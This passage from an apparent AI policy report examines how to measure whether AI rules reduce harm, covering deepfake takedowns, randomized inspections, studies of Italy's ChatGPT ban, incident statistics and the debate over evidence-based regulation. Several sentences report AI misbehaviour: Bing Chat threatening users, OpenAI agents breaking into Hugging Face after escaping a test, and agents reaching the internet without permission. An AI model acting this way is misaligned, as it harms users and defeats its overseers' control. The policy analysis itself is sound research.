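In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) propose extending such duties to app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found deepfake pornography linked to 50 of them, including 46 women. Manipulated images of eight members were online at the time. Another 22 had pages that placed their portrait or biography beside a link to an image-generating tool. Even if the tool uses an open-weight model, such a page depends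 on a host and a search engine, and a regulator can give orders to both.

But removing one site has limited effect. Search results still listed pages about 26 members on domains that had already been removed, and Shultz and colleagues want search engines to delete such results automatically. They also point out that the United States and Britain require platforms to remove these images within 48 hours, while the EU sets no fixed deadline. Tougher law alone may not be enough. A study of three forums devoted to such images, by Cuevas and Ribeiro and cited by Fontana and colleagues, found that a new US regulation did not suppress activity on the forums.

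For the most dangerous capabilities, regulators therefore have to rely mainly on measures before release, such as filtering the training data.

### Definitions, usage data and recall drills

Researchers first need a common way to count incidents. The OECD's incident monitor, which uses AI to write its summaries, has two entries, *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026) and *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), for what appears to be the same episode. One could reasonably count that episode as one incident, as 23,000 or as three million. A shared standard should record the episode once and list the number of harmful outputs, the number of people affected and the dates separately. Each report should also define harm, so that a count that includes images of people in swimwear isn't compared with one limited to nudity.

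Researchers also need data on how people use a system. Fontana and colleagues had to collect theirs through ten accounts that repeatedly checked Grok's public replies, and they could not see private use or the total volume. A company could publish weekly totals of requests, refusals and confirmed harmful outputs for each product without releasing any conversations. Independent researchers could then check a random sample under strict privacy rules. X is challenging an EU fine in court, arguing in part that the European Commission interpreted X's duty to give researchers data too broadly (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case T-120/26*, 2026).

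Regulators should test how well they can have a system withdrawn before they need to do it. A developer could switch off a harmless feature on a regulator's signal and measure how long the feature kept working on the developer's website, in its apps and in its business customers' products. For open-weight models, researchers could publish a harmless model, wait a month, ask the main hosts to remove it, and count how many copies remained online after a day, a week and a month. They should also count copies under other names, because a host that deletes only the original page may leave dozens of modified versions online.

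## How could one show that an intervention reduces harm?

Sexualised images became much rarer on X after it restricted Grok, but nobody could tell how much of the decline would have happened anyway. To show that a rule reduced harm, an evaluator has to estimate how much harm would have occurred without it, and every method of estimating this depends on an assumption that may be false.

| Design | Comparison | Assumption | AI case |
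|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Firms that a lottery picks and firms that it doesn't | Treating one firm doesn't affect the others | Random inspections of employers that use hiring software |
| Before and after, in several places | The change where a rule applies and the change elsewhere | Without the rule, both places would have changed alike | Italy's ban on ChatGPT |
| Cutoff | Firms just above a legal threshold and firms just below it | Firms can't choose their side | New York's threshold of $500 million in revenue |
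| Covert testing | What a firm does for a disguised tester and what the rule requires | The firm can't recognise the tester | Invented job applicants |
| Laboratory test | The same system with and without a safeguard | The test resembles real use | Volunteers who try to misuse a model |
| Simulation | An artificial market with and without a rule | The artificial market works like the real one | Public or secret test questions |

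### Leaving the choice to a lottery

If an agency chooses at random which firms to inspect, the inspected firms resemble the others on average, even in ways nobody has measured. The Gujarat trial assigned auditors to factories at random, and a regulator could do the same with inspections or even letters.

Agencies usually send inspectors where they expect trouble, so inspected workplaces may have more injuries than others even if every inspection helps. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), on workplace safety in the United States, warns that ordinary comparisons of the two groups can be highly inaccurate for this reason, even after statistical adjustment.

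California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of the chosen workplaces with 409 similar ones. Inspections lowered the injury rate by 9.4% (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%) and the cost of injuries by 26%, and the researchers found no evidence of lost jobs or sales. The wide interval shows that even 818 workplaces gave only a rough estimate of the effect on injuries.

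The US Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its evidence as moderate. The researchers didn't have the list of workplaces that the inspection agency had used for its lottery, so they had to find comparison workplaces themselves. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip workplaces that the lottery had picked. An AI regulator could avoid both problems by keeping the list and recording every inspection it skips.

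New York City could choose at random which employers to inspect, then compare how the hiring tools of inspected and uninspected employers treat applicants. This would measure the effect of an inspection, but not of Local Law 144 as a whole, because uninspected employers also have to obey the law and may fear an inspection.

*Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020) describes an experiment in which researchers warned website operators about a privacy fault on their sites. Within two months, 56.6% of them had fixed it, compared with 9.2% of operators who got no warning. Letters worked better than emails by 11 percentage points on average, and warnings from university lawyers worked slightly better than those from computer scientists.

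The European Union's AI Office could try this with the 46 models that seemed to lack a summary of their training data in early December. If it warned the providers of 23 of these models, chosen at random, and they responded as the website operators did, about 13 of those models would get a summary, compared with two of the other 23. Chance would rarely produce such a large difference. But the experiment would measure only compliance, and a published summary may not protect anyone.

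### Italy bans ChatGPT for four weeks

Governments can rarely apply a national law to a random half of the country, so researchers compare how different places change over time. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the end of March 2023 and lifted the ban four weeks later, after OpenAI had responded to those concerns.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) used the ban to study software developers, comparing those in Italy with those in France and Portugal. It measured how many projects, code changes and proposed changes each person made every week on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The data covered 88,022 people for eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks of the ban and four weeks after it.

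The method is called difference-in-differences. If activity fell from 100 to 90 in Italy during the ban, and from 100 to 96 in the other countries because of Easter, Italy would presumably have fallen to 96 without the ban, so the ban would explain only the other six points. Bonabi and colleagues estimated the actual loss at 6.4%, with a margin of error from about 2% to 10%. The newest quarter of users had a loss of 15.2%, while more experienced users showed no significant change.

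The method assumes that, without the ban, activity in Italy would have followed the same trend as in France and Portugal. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in trends before the ban, but this check wasn't very sensitive. Seven and eight weeks before the ban, Italy's relative activity was 6.6% and 6.0% higher than in the last week before it. Chance could explain these differences, but they are as large as the effect.

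Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied the same ban and got a different answer.

| | Bonabi and colleagues | Kreitmeir and Raschky |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison countries | France and Portugal | Austria, France and Spain |
| People | 88,022 | Over 36,000 |
| Period | 16 weeks | Four working days before the ban and four after |
| Outcome | Amount of activity per week | Whether a person was active on a given day |
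| Less experienced users | 15.2% less activity | About 10% more likely to be active in the first two working days |
| More experienced users | No significant change | No systematic change overall; slightly less routine work |

Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short for software projects, which take weeks. The choice of outcome also matters. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), an earlier version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's paper, emphasised a brief fall in software releases.

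The studies also disagree about what Italians could use instead. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that rival chatbots remained accessible, while Bonabi and colleagues give later dates for those chatbots' European launches. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found tentative evidence that Italians quickly turned to virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. If people got around the ban, its measured effect would be smaller than the effect of losing access completely.

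Both studies measure the ban's drawbacks, and neither shows whether it protected anyone's privacy. Showing that would require measuring a different outcome, such as the number of people whose personal details ChatGPT revealed. It might also require a different comparison group. If OpenAI satisfied the Italian regulator by changing ChatGPT everywhere, people in France and Portugal got the same protection, and comparing them with Italians would show no benefit. Programmers leave a public record of their work every day, but few people ever learn of a privacy violation, so an evaluation that counts only what is easy to count will tend to make a rule look worse than it is.

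### Two platform laws that researchers could evaluate

When a law starts at different times in different places, researchers can make several comparisons instead of one. Since 2023, twenty-five US states have begun requiring pornography sites to check that visitors are adults. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) compares states where sites had begun restricting access with states where they hadn't, using browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 people.

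Of every 100 hours people had spent on the top sites, 50 were on sites that ignored the law. Another 30 continued through VPNs, 10 moved to the sites that ignored the law, and only 10 stopped. Pornhub, the largest site, blocked everyone in most of these states, so measuring only its local traffic would have made the effect look much larger. If only some developers obey an AI law, regulators could overestimate its effect in the same way by measuring only those developers.

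The panel included only adults, although the laws aim to protect children. In *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026) studied the same laws using data on Google searches. They registered their analysis in advance, which makes it harder to choose a method after seeing which one gives the most striking result. The conflicting Italian studies show how much the choice of method can matter.

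In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) studied whether a German law reduced anti-refugee crime as well as online hate. From January 2018, the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) threatened large social media platforms with fines of up to €50 million for failing to remove hateful posts promptly. They found that tweets about refugees from the most toxic quarter of users became 19% less toxic. Anti-refugee crimes also fell more in towns where more people followed the far-right party AfD on Facebook, by an extra 1% for each standard deviation increase in followers per resident.

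The researchers also built a "synthetic" Germany, a weighted mix of other countries whose earlier hate crime figures resembled Germany's. After the law, Germany had about 250 fewer hate crimes a year than this mix. The town comparison could mislead if tension over refugees was fading fastest where the AfD was strong, and the country comparison could if something else changed in Germany in 2018. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, their agreement is more convincing than either result alone.

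This study is a good model for AI because a charity recorded the attacks on refugees, so platforms could not lower the count by reporting less. The researchers also had 10,080 incidents to work with, far more than anyone has recorded for severe harm from frontier AI.

### Firms just above and just below a threshold

NetzDG covered only platforms with more than two million users, and New York's RAISE Act places its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A researcher could compare developers with revenues of $450 million and $550 million, which should be alike in most ways except their legal duties. But there may be at most one or two frontier developers in that range, and a company can delay a contract to stay below the threshold. If several companies reported $499 million, that would suggest they were doing this.

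A date can also serve as a cutoff. The EU's high-risk duties begin for hiring software on 2 December 2027 and will mostly exempt tools already on the market. Researchers could use the same set of applicants to test hiring tools that went on sale shortly before and shortly after that date. This comparison is more promising than one between frontier developers because there are many more hiring tools. It would fail if vendors rushed their worst products to market before the deadline, so researchers would have to check whether unusually many tools launched just before it.

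### Disguised testers and volunteers

Covert testing shows whether a firm follows a rule when it doesn't know anyone is checking. Testers could send employers pairs of applications from invented people with the same qualifications but different apparent ages, and count how often the software rejects the older one. Covert tests are especially useful for measuring the outcome of a randomised study. A regulator could warn a random half of employers, then send invented applications to all of them and compare the two groups.

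A laboratory test shows whether the required safeguard works at all. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers trials that give randomly chosen people access to AI and measure how it affects their behaviour or performance. To test a filter, researchers could ask volunteers to attempt a harmless task that resembles a dangerous one, with half using a model that has the filter and half using the same model without it.

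The guidelines warn that policymakers can't trust trials that are too small or poorly designed. If 20% of volunteers succeed without the filter and 10% succeed with it, researchers need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 30 in each group, they would usually miss it, and readers might wrongly conclude that the filter doesn't work.

Volunteers may also be less skilled and persistent than real attackers, and a company may install a weaker filter than the one in the trial. A good laboratory result therefore supports only one link in the effect chain.

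### An artificial market for AI tests

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six AI developers, an organisation that publishes test scores, a regulator, funders, news media and 51 groups of customers. In one version, language models played the developers, the regulator and the funders, and decided each month how to spend money or whether to intervene. In the other, these decisions followed fixed rules. Each run lasted 40 rounds.

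The researchers asked whether keeping test questions secret, so that developers can't train for them, makes the scores more informative. For each test, they measured the gap between a model's score and how well the model served the customers whose needs the test best matched. With language models making the decisions, secrecy narrowed the gap on ten of the 13 tests. It widened the gap on the other three, which covered following instructions, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning, in all ten runs.

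Scores rose even though customers were served no better, because the secret tests rewarded a slightly different mix of skills. The clinical test mainly measured knowledge, but its secret version gave more credit for reasoning, in which the developers had invested heavily.

This is a useful warning for a regulator who plans to require secret tests, but much of the result depends on the researchers' choices, including the mix of skills. When they started the fixed-rule version with a test of specialist knowledge, the gaps for the clinical and legal tests no longer widened. In that version, at least 93% of the change came from the new scoring rather than from developers changing what they built.

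A simulation can show that a side effect is possible and what would produce it, so researchers know what to look for on real leaderboards. It can't show how common or large the effect is. Dave and colleagues say their simulation isn't meant to predict outcomes. They suggest using it to study transparency laws such as SB 53 and audits of voluntary safety commitments, but have not yet done so.

*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to compare combinations of policies before governments pay for trials. It weighs cost and public preferences against perceived harm reduction, so a policy that sounds protective could score well even if it doesn't reduce harm.

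### Why frontier AI is harder to study

Only about half a dozen companies would supply most of the data on frontier models. If six companies were assigned to groups at random, the three most careful ones could easily end up in the same group.

These companies also sell the same model almost everywhere, which makes comparisons between places unreliable. If a developer responds to a New York law by changing its model for all customers, failures might fall from 100 to 50 in both New York and Texas. A difference-in-differences estimate of the law's effect would be zero, even though the law prevented half the harm in both states.

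The White House Accord's first deadlines and the start of the New York and Illinois laws will also come within about a month of each other. If incidents drop in 2027, it will be nearly impossible to tell which of these caused the drop, or whether the companies would have improved anyway after the Hugging Face attack.

Companies can adapt to whatever evaluators measure. If a law halves the true number of near misses from 40 a year to 20, but also makes companies report half of them instead of a quarter, the regulator receives ten reports a year both before and after the law, and the improvement doesn't show. A company could produce the opposite error by classifying fewer events as incidents, so that reports fall even if harm doesn't.

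Experiments inside companies could avoid some of the problems of comparing companies or countries. A developer could introduce a new safeguard for a random tenth of its customers first and compare their accounts with the rest for a month. Researchers would then have millions of accounts to compare instead of six companies, and the method would work even if the model is the same worldwide. It would still miss harm that an account in one group causes to people in the other, and the group with the safeguard would have to include enough people who might misuse the model.

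### How many years of data would it take?

Suppose frontier AI causes an average of four serious incidents a year, and a rule reduces the average to two. If incidents happen independently at a steady average rate, the number in a given year follows a Poisson distribution. Even without the rule, nearly one year in four would then have two incidents or fewer.

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and no more than a 5% chance of finding one that doesn't exist. To compare incident rates of a and b per year, the time they need on each side of the rule's start is approximately

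T = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (a + b) / (a − b)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% requirements. With a = 4 and b = 2, this is 7.84 × 6 / 4, or about 12 years before the rule and 12 years after it. For a law that starts in January 2027, the baseline would have to begin in 2015, well before ChatGPT existed. The answer would arrive at the end of 2038.

Counting near misses could give an answer much sooner. If they are ten times as common and the rule also halves them, from 40 a year to 20, the formula gives 1.18 years, or about 14 months, of data before the rule and the same after it.

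| Effect of the rule | Serious incidents alone | Near misses, ten times as common |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the rate | 12 years on each side | 14 months on each side |
| Cuts the rate by a quarter | 55 years on each side | 5.5 years on each side |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that nothing else changes. A comparison group that averages four serious incidents a year throughout would help rule out other causes, but its numbers also vary randomly, so researchers would need about 27 years of data on each side of the intervention to detect the same halving.

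Counting near misses is useful only if halving them would also roughly halve serious harm. This is plausible when both have the same cause. An agent that reaches the internet without permission and does nothing there has escaped in much the same way as one that goes on to attack a company. But a rule that prevents such escapes may do nothing about a person who uses a model to plan an attack. Researchers could check whether companies and products with more near misses per task also have more serious incidents. They should repeat the check after the rule takes effect, because companies may concentrate on the near misses that are easiest to prevent.

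### What legislators can build into a law

Australia planned an evaluation of its social media age limit before the law took effect. Since 10 December 2025, the law has required certain social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. The online safety regulator, eSafety, describes how it is studying the effects in its *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation Methodology Report* (2026). It surveyed more than 4,000 parents and children before the requirement began and is following them for two years. With consent, it links their answers to school test results and medical records, and it tracks phone use for some participants.

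eSafety, the regulator, leads the study of the law it enforces, which is a conflict of interest. However, its agreements with universities let researchers publish whatever they find. eSafety can check their papers for factual errors and confidential material but can't block publication.

The baseline survey made it possible to measure what had changed after three months. According to eSafety, the share of under-16s with an account had fallen from 52.4% to 42.1%, but the share using social media with or without an account had fallen only from 85.9% to 81.5%.

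The evaluation's main weakness is that the law took effect everywhere at once. Researchers plan to compare children who lost their accounts with children who kept them, but the two groups may also differ in other ways, such as how closely their parents supervise them. eSafety therefore expects the evidence that the law contributed to a change to be stronger than the evidence that it caused one. It also expects about half of the sample to drop out at each survey. If half of the remaining participants left each time, about 250 of the original 4,000 would complete the fifth survey.

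The law requires a government review within two years, and eSafety's *Social media age restrictions evaluation* gives 2027 as the review's starting date. But the evaluation's final report isn't due until early 2028, and some effects may take five to ten years to appear. Legislators should base the review date on when the data could show whether the law works.

AI laws have few comparable provisions. SB 53 provides for updates to its definitions and for published statistics on whistleblower reports, but neither supplies a baseline from before the law. The EU's duties for high-risk systems start on different dates, but the dates depend on the type of product, and hiring software and medical devices differ too much to serve as each other's comparison group. Regulators would learn more by randomly choosing some employers to start a year before the others.

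Regulatory sandboxes offer another opportunity. As Prabhakar and colleagues explain, they let a company test a system in a controlled setting before wider use. Companies usually choose whether to apply, and careful ones may be more likely to apply, so the results can overstate how well a rule would work for all companies. If 60 suitable companies apply for 30 places, a regulator could choose the participants by lottery and require every applicant to agree in advance to share the same data, whether or not it gets a place.

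The EU still has a year to collect a baseline for hiring software. It could ask a random sample of employers how often their tools select applicants of each sex and age group, repeat the survey in 2028 and 2029, and give independent researchers the records with names removed.

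## Should governments regulate before the evidence is in?

Measuring the effect of a frontier AI law could take more than a decade, and the technology will have changed many times by then. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by an international group of experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes rapidly while evidence about new risks and how to reduce them emerges slowly. A government that acts early may adopt a useless rule that is hard to undo, but if it waits, it may act only after the harm has happened.

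### How much evidence is enough?

California's SB 1047 made this dispute public in 2024. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed the bill because they saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties, and Governor Newsom called for an evidence-based approach when he vetoed it. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, similarly said that when rules commit a government heavily, the risks used to justify them "should meet a high evidentiary standard".

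Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that setting too high a standard of evidence can keep governments from ever getting the evidence they need. One reason is that companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Another reason is that researchers study what they can measure. They can easily detect when a model openly insults a group of people, but subtler prejudice in its choice of words is harder to detect.

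A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. By the formula for clean trials, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules now, because those rules produce evidence.

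Bommasani's position is closer to this than the quarrel suggests. Bommasani was a lead author of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which supplied the "trust but verify" approach behind SB 53. Many supporters of evidence-based policy, Bommasani included, want governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more, track harm after release and protect outsiders who probe models in good faith. They also favour agreeing in advance on what a government will do if particular evidence appears, which people can do even if they disagree about whether it will appear. The remaining dispute is mostly about how strong the case must be before a government bans or delays something.

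### Fifteen ways to produce evidence

Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals for regulation, none of which depends on which AI risk turns out to be most serious.

| Type | Goals |
|---|---|
| Institution | A government institute that studies risks and evaluates systems |
| Documents from developers | Registration of frontier systems; basic facts and intended uses; internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risks; reports on use and effects after release; security measures; computing power used; shutdown procedures |
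| Scrutiny of the documents | Redacted copies for the public and full copies for the authorities; power for courts to compare a developer's documents with those of its peers |
| Other sources of information | Labels on AI-generated content; protection for whistleblowers; incident reports |

Most of the list consists of documents because a company otherwise has a reason not to write down dangers. Lawyers commonly warn engineers that an email about a design fault may help the other side in a lawsuit.

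They then checked which goals seven jurisdictions had met by February 2025.

| Jurisdiction | Met | Partly met | Only proposed, in full or in part | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| United States (federal) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

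The comparison is out of date for the United States, where California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on frontier models. CSIS found that the state bills that became law were modest and matched what the industry already did, while the most demanding bills failed.

The number of goals a country meets is also a poor measure of how much evidence it produces. Britain met only one goal, by having an institute, but that institute, AISI, runs tests that provide some of the best public evidence about frontier models. New York City, by contrast, required audits of hiring software and got many documents with missing or invented data.

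SB 53's penalties favour vague commitments. Letting courts compare a developer's vague document with a competitor's specific one could correct this by making vagueness risky too, but unfortunately no jurisdiction allowed it.

Casper and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that the goals are too burdensome, and they reply that leading developers have already promised to do much of this work. The second is that reports will lead to stricter rules. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. The second reply is stronger, because the burden varies widely between goals. Registering a model may take an afternoon, but an independent assessment can cost over a million dollars, so the cost of each goal needs to be judged separately.

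### Is AI like tobacco?

Casper and colleagues compare some calls for more evidence about AI with the campaigns that delayed action on tobacco and fossil fuels. They quote a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence".

In 1964 the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, based partly on studies that compared the death rates of smokers and non-smokers. In 1965 the tobacco industry was disputing a harm that researchers had already measured. Nobody has measured a catastrophe caused by frontier AI, so people who say the evidence is missing may be right, whatever their motives.

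The comparison with tobacco works better for harms that people have already counted. It would have been fair, for example, if a company had asked for years of further study before anyone acted on Grok's sexualised images.

The ozone layer is a closer parallel for frontier AI. Scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led people to look, according to the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, whom Casper and colleagues quote. Something similar has happened with AI agents. Critics of SB 1047 dismissed loss of control as science fiction, and two years later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That attack confirmed that agents can escape from a test, but not that an escape will lead to a catastrophe. Ozone scientists also had a specific chemical reaction to test, while forecasts of an AI catastrophe depend on a longer series of assumptions.

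The warnings about tobacco, fossil fuels and ozone depletion were right. But we can't use these cases to estimate how often warnings about a new technology are right, because people remember false alarms less well.

### The case for restraint

A mistaken rule can also cause deaths. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) says that excessive regulation of nuclear power has probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths, because people kept breathing pollution that nuclear plants could have helped prevent. These deaths are hard to see because no accident report lists them.

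The most immediate cost is compliance. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could make up as much as 17% of an AI system's total cost, and another that it could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. The 17% figure dates from 2021, three years before the Act became law. A fixed cost of €400,000 would take 20% of a start-up's budget of €2 million, but only 0.04% of a larger company's budget of €1 billion.

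Better evidence about who bears such costs comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg followed more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after enforcement began, the websites' use of outside technology vendors fell by 15% for visitors from the EU. The websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, so vendor concentration rose by 17%. The overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, but the effect persisted among advertising vendors.

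*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews other studies, which found that the GDPR reduced technology firms' profits by 2.1% and raised production costs by 0.1% to 0.6%. The costs were modest on average but fell mainly on small firms, so the review recommends reserving the heaviest duties for the largest companies, as the laws on frontier models are already meant to do. However, a company may stay just below a threshold to avoid these duties, a concern that Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports about SB 53.

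A rule can also outlive the technology it was written for. Winter and Bullock give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but even several times that amount would have been far below the bill's threshold.

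These arguments are strongest against broad and rigid rules. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports an official estimate that California's privacy rules on risk assessments and automated decisions would cost businesses about $1 billion in the first year. By contrast, the US government proposed in 2024 that companies with the largest models and computing clusters report to it every quarter. It expected this reporting to take at most 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each.

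Industry groups thought this estimate far too low, and SIIA (2024), a software trade association, objected that quarterly reports would impose "significant operational burdens". One technology executive estimated that they would cost each company up to $815,500 a year. Winter and Bullock, who generally oppose early regulation, call the proposal extremely light and compare it to roughly five companies sending an email every few months. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the order behind it, so nobody learned how burdensome the reports would have been.

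### Preparing without restricting

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy rules for now but build the ability to regulate well later. Their programme includes reports to government, audits, whistleblower protection, more government testing and definitions an agency can update. They argue that it takes years to recruit experts and set up secure ways to handle sensitive information, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will start too late. This argument fits the record in California, where the state began to rely on companies' safety frameworks before it had much capacity to check them.

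They also argue that governments should spend almost without limit on preparation, because even a 5% chance of helping would justify the money. That goes too far, because governments have other uses for their money and the same reasoning would justify nearly any project with a small chance of affecting AI.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society but think that people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology. They criticise both technologists who ignore this lag and people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them. In medicine, for example, they would ask how regulators could make drug trials faster and more efficient, so that patients benefit from drugs that AI helps to discover. They think the most neglected defence against risk is resilience, society's ability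 to withstand harm.

Resilience partly avoids the evidence dilemma. A hospital that secures its network against AI agents is also better protected against human criminals, even if the agents never attack. But the hospital pays for this protection, not the developer that created the danger. Resilience also does little for a job applicant rejected by a biased program, or for a woman whose photograph a stranger has altered.

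### What is a warning worth?

A reporting duty prevents no harm by itself, but it can be worth its cost if it leads to better decisions later. Suppose a government is considering whether to require strict isolation for every test in which a model could attack other systems. This safeguard would cost $3 billion over five years. There is a 10% chance that the risk is serious. If it is, companies would cause $20 billion of harm without the safeguard and none with it.

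Without more information, the government should do nothing, because the expected harm (0.10 × $20 billion = $2 billion) is less than the cost of the safeguard.

Now suppose the government can require reports of near misses, at a cost of $60 million over the five years. This is about what 15 companies would pay at the executive's estimate of $815,500 each per year. If the risk is serious, the reports provide a warning 70% of the time. If it isn't, they produce a false alarm 10% of the time. The government requires the safeguard only after a warning.

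| Policy | Average cost if the risk is serious | Average cost if it is not | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $20 billion | $0 | $2 billion |
| Require the safeguard now | $3 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Require reports, then decide | $8.16 billion | $0.36 billion | $1.14 billion |

The reporting duty saves $860 million on average. After a warning, the chance that the risk is serious rises from 10% to 44%. The expected harm is then $8.75 billion, which easily justifies the safeguard.

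A process rule can be cheap and still not be worth its cost. If the government acts on only half of the warnings, the duty's average saving falls to $400 million. If the reports barely distinguish serious risks from other risks, the duty is worth nothing. Suppose they produce a warning 30% of the time when the risk is serious and 25% of the time when it isn't. A warning then raises the chance of serious risk to only about 12%, which is too low to justify the safeguard. The government would make the same decision with or without the reports, so the $60 million would buy nothing.

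The decision here doesn't require a precise estimate of the risk, though some critics reject such calculations altogether. *AI Snake Oil*, a book by Narayanan and Kapoor that Casper and colleagues quote, argues that estimating the probability of a disaster from highly advanced AI is not meaningful without past data. But with the other numbers unchanged, requiring reports first has the lowest expected loss whenever the chance of serious risk is between about 3% and 34%, so people who disagree widely about the danger could still agree on requiring reports.

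### When waiting costs more than a mistake

In this example, the reports arrive before the harm does. Suppose instead that conclusive evidence will arrive after a year, but a serious risk has a 25% chance of causing the $20 billion harm before then. Waiting costs 0.10 × 0.25 × $20 billion = $0.5 billion on average. Requiring the safeguard for the year costs $0.6 billion, so waiting is slightly better.

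If the harm would be $30 billion, waiting costs $0.75 billion on average, and the government should act at once, even though there is a 90% chance that the rule will prove unnecessary.

This conclusion depends on being able to repeal the rule. If the harm would be $30 billion, a rule that the government can drop after a year is worth adopting when the chance of serious risk is above 8%. That threshold rises to 30% if a mistaken rule would stay in force for all five years. Legislators who are unsure about a rule can therefore make it much easier to justify by giving it an expiry date.

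Economists have also studied how fast society should adopt a technology while it learns about the dangers. In the model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, society learns over time, and the best policy is gradual adoption. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, the model recommends slower adoption when the technology improves faster. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* assumes instead that people discover harms by using the technology. That assumption generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse the adoption later.

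The second argument applies better to a model on a company's own servers than to an open-weight model, which nobody can recall. Even when a company can restrict its model, doing so doesn't undo the harm the model has caused. X restricted Grok within weeks, but by then Grok had posted millions of sexualised images.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both kinds of learning. They propose a cap on how far a company can scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The company may go more slowly than the cap allows. In their model, the company has more to gain from success, or less to lose from failure, than society does, so if it chooses to slow down, everyone else benefits too. They prove that such a cap gives the best guaranteed result whatever the company privately knows, and that the regulator will have no reason to abandon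 it later.

The proof assumes that a regulator can measure the technology's scale and enforce the cap, and neither is easy for frontier AI. For example, a cap on training compute would have missed much of the recent progress that came from better algorithms.

### Who would do the research?

Public institutes are best placed to test dangerous capabilities, because they can work with secret information and warn potential victims. But *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Office and national safety institutes must divide limited resources among many risks. It calls research into loss of control a regulatory safeguard in itself, but this is true only if somebody uses the results.

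Universities could evaluate the rules themselves, for instance by comparing employers that a city inspects with employers that it doesn't. But universities aren't fully independent of the technology industry. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found that a large majority of computer science faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or received money from them. They also criticise *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* because five of its 17 authors had company ties that it didn't disclose. A note later added to the article says that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them, and some of the group have listed their ties in later work. A legislator should know about such ties before relying on an argument, though they don't make the argument wrong.

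Non-profit organisations can study questions that neither companies nor governments want to ask. METR already investigates incidents. In November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced STABL, a research organisation that plans to measure AI's benefits and harms, examine its effects on jobs and look for ways to improve resilience. Its CRUX project will regularly test AI agents on long, open-ended tasks, including AI research.

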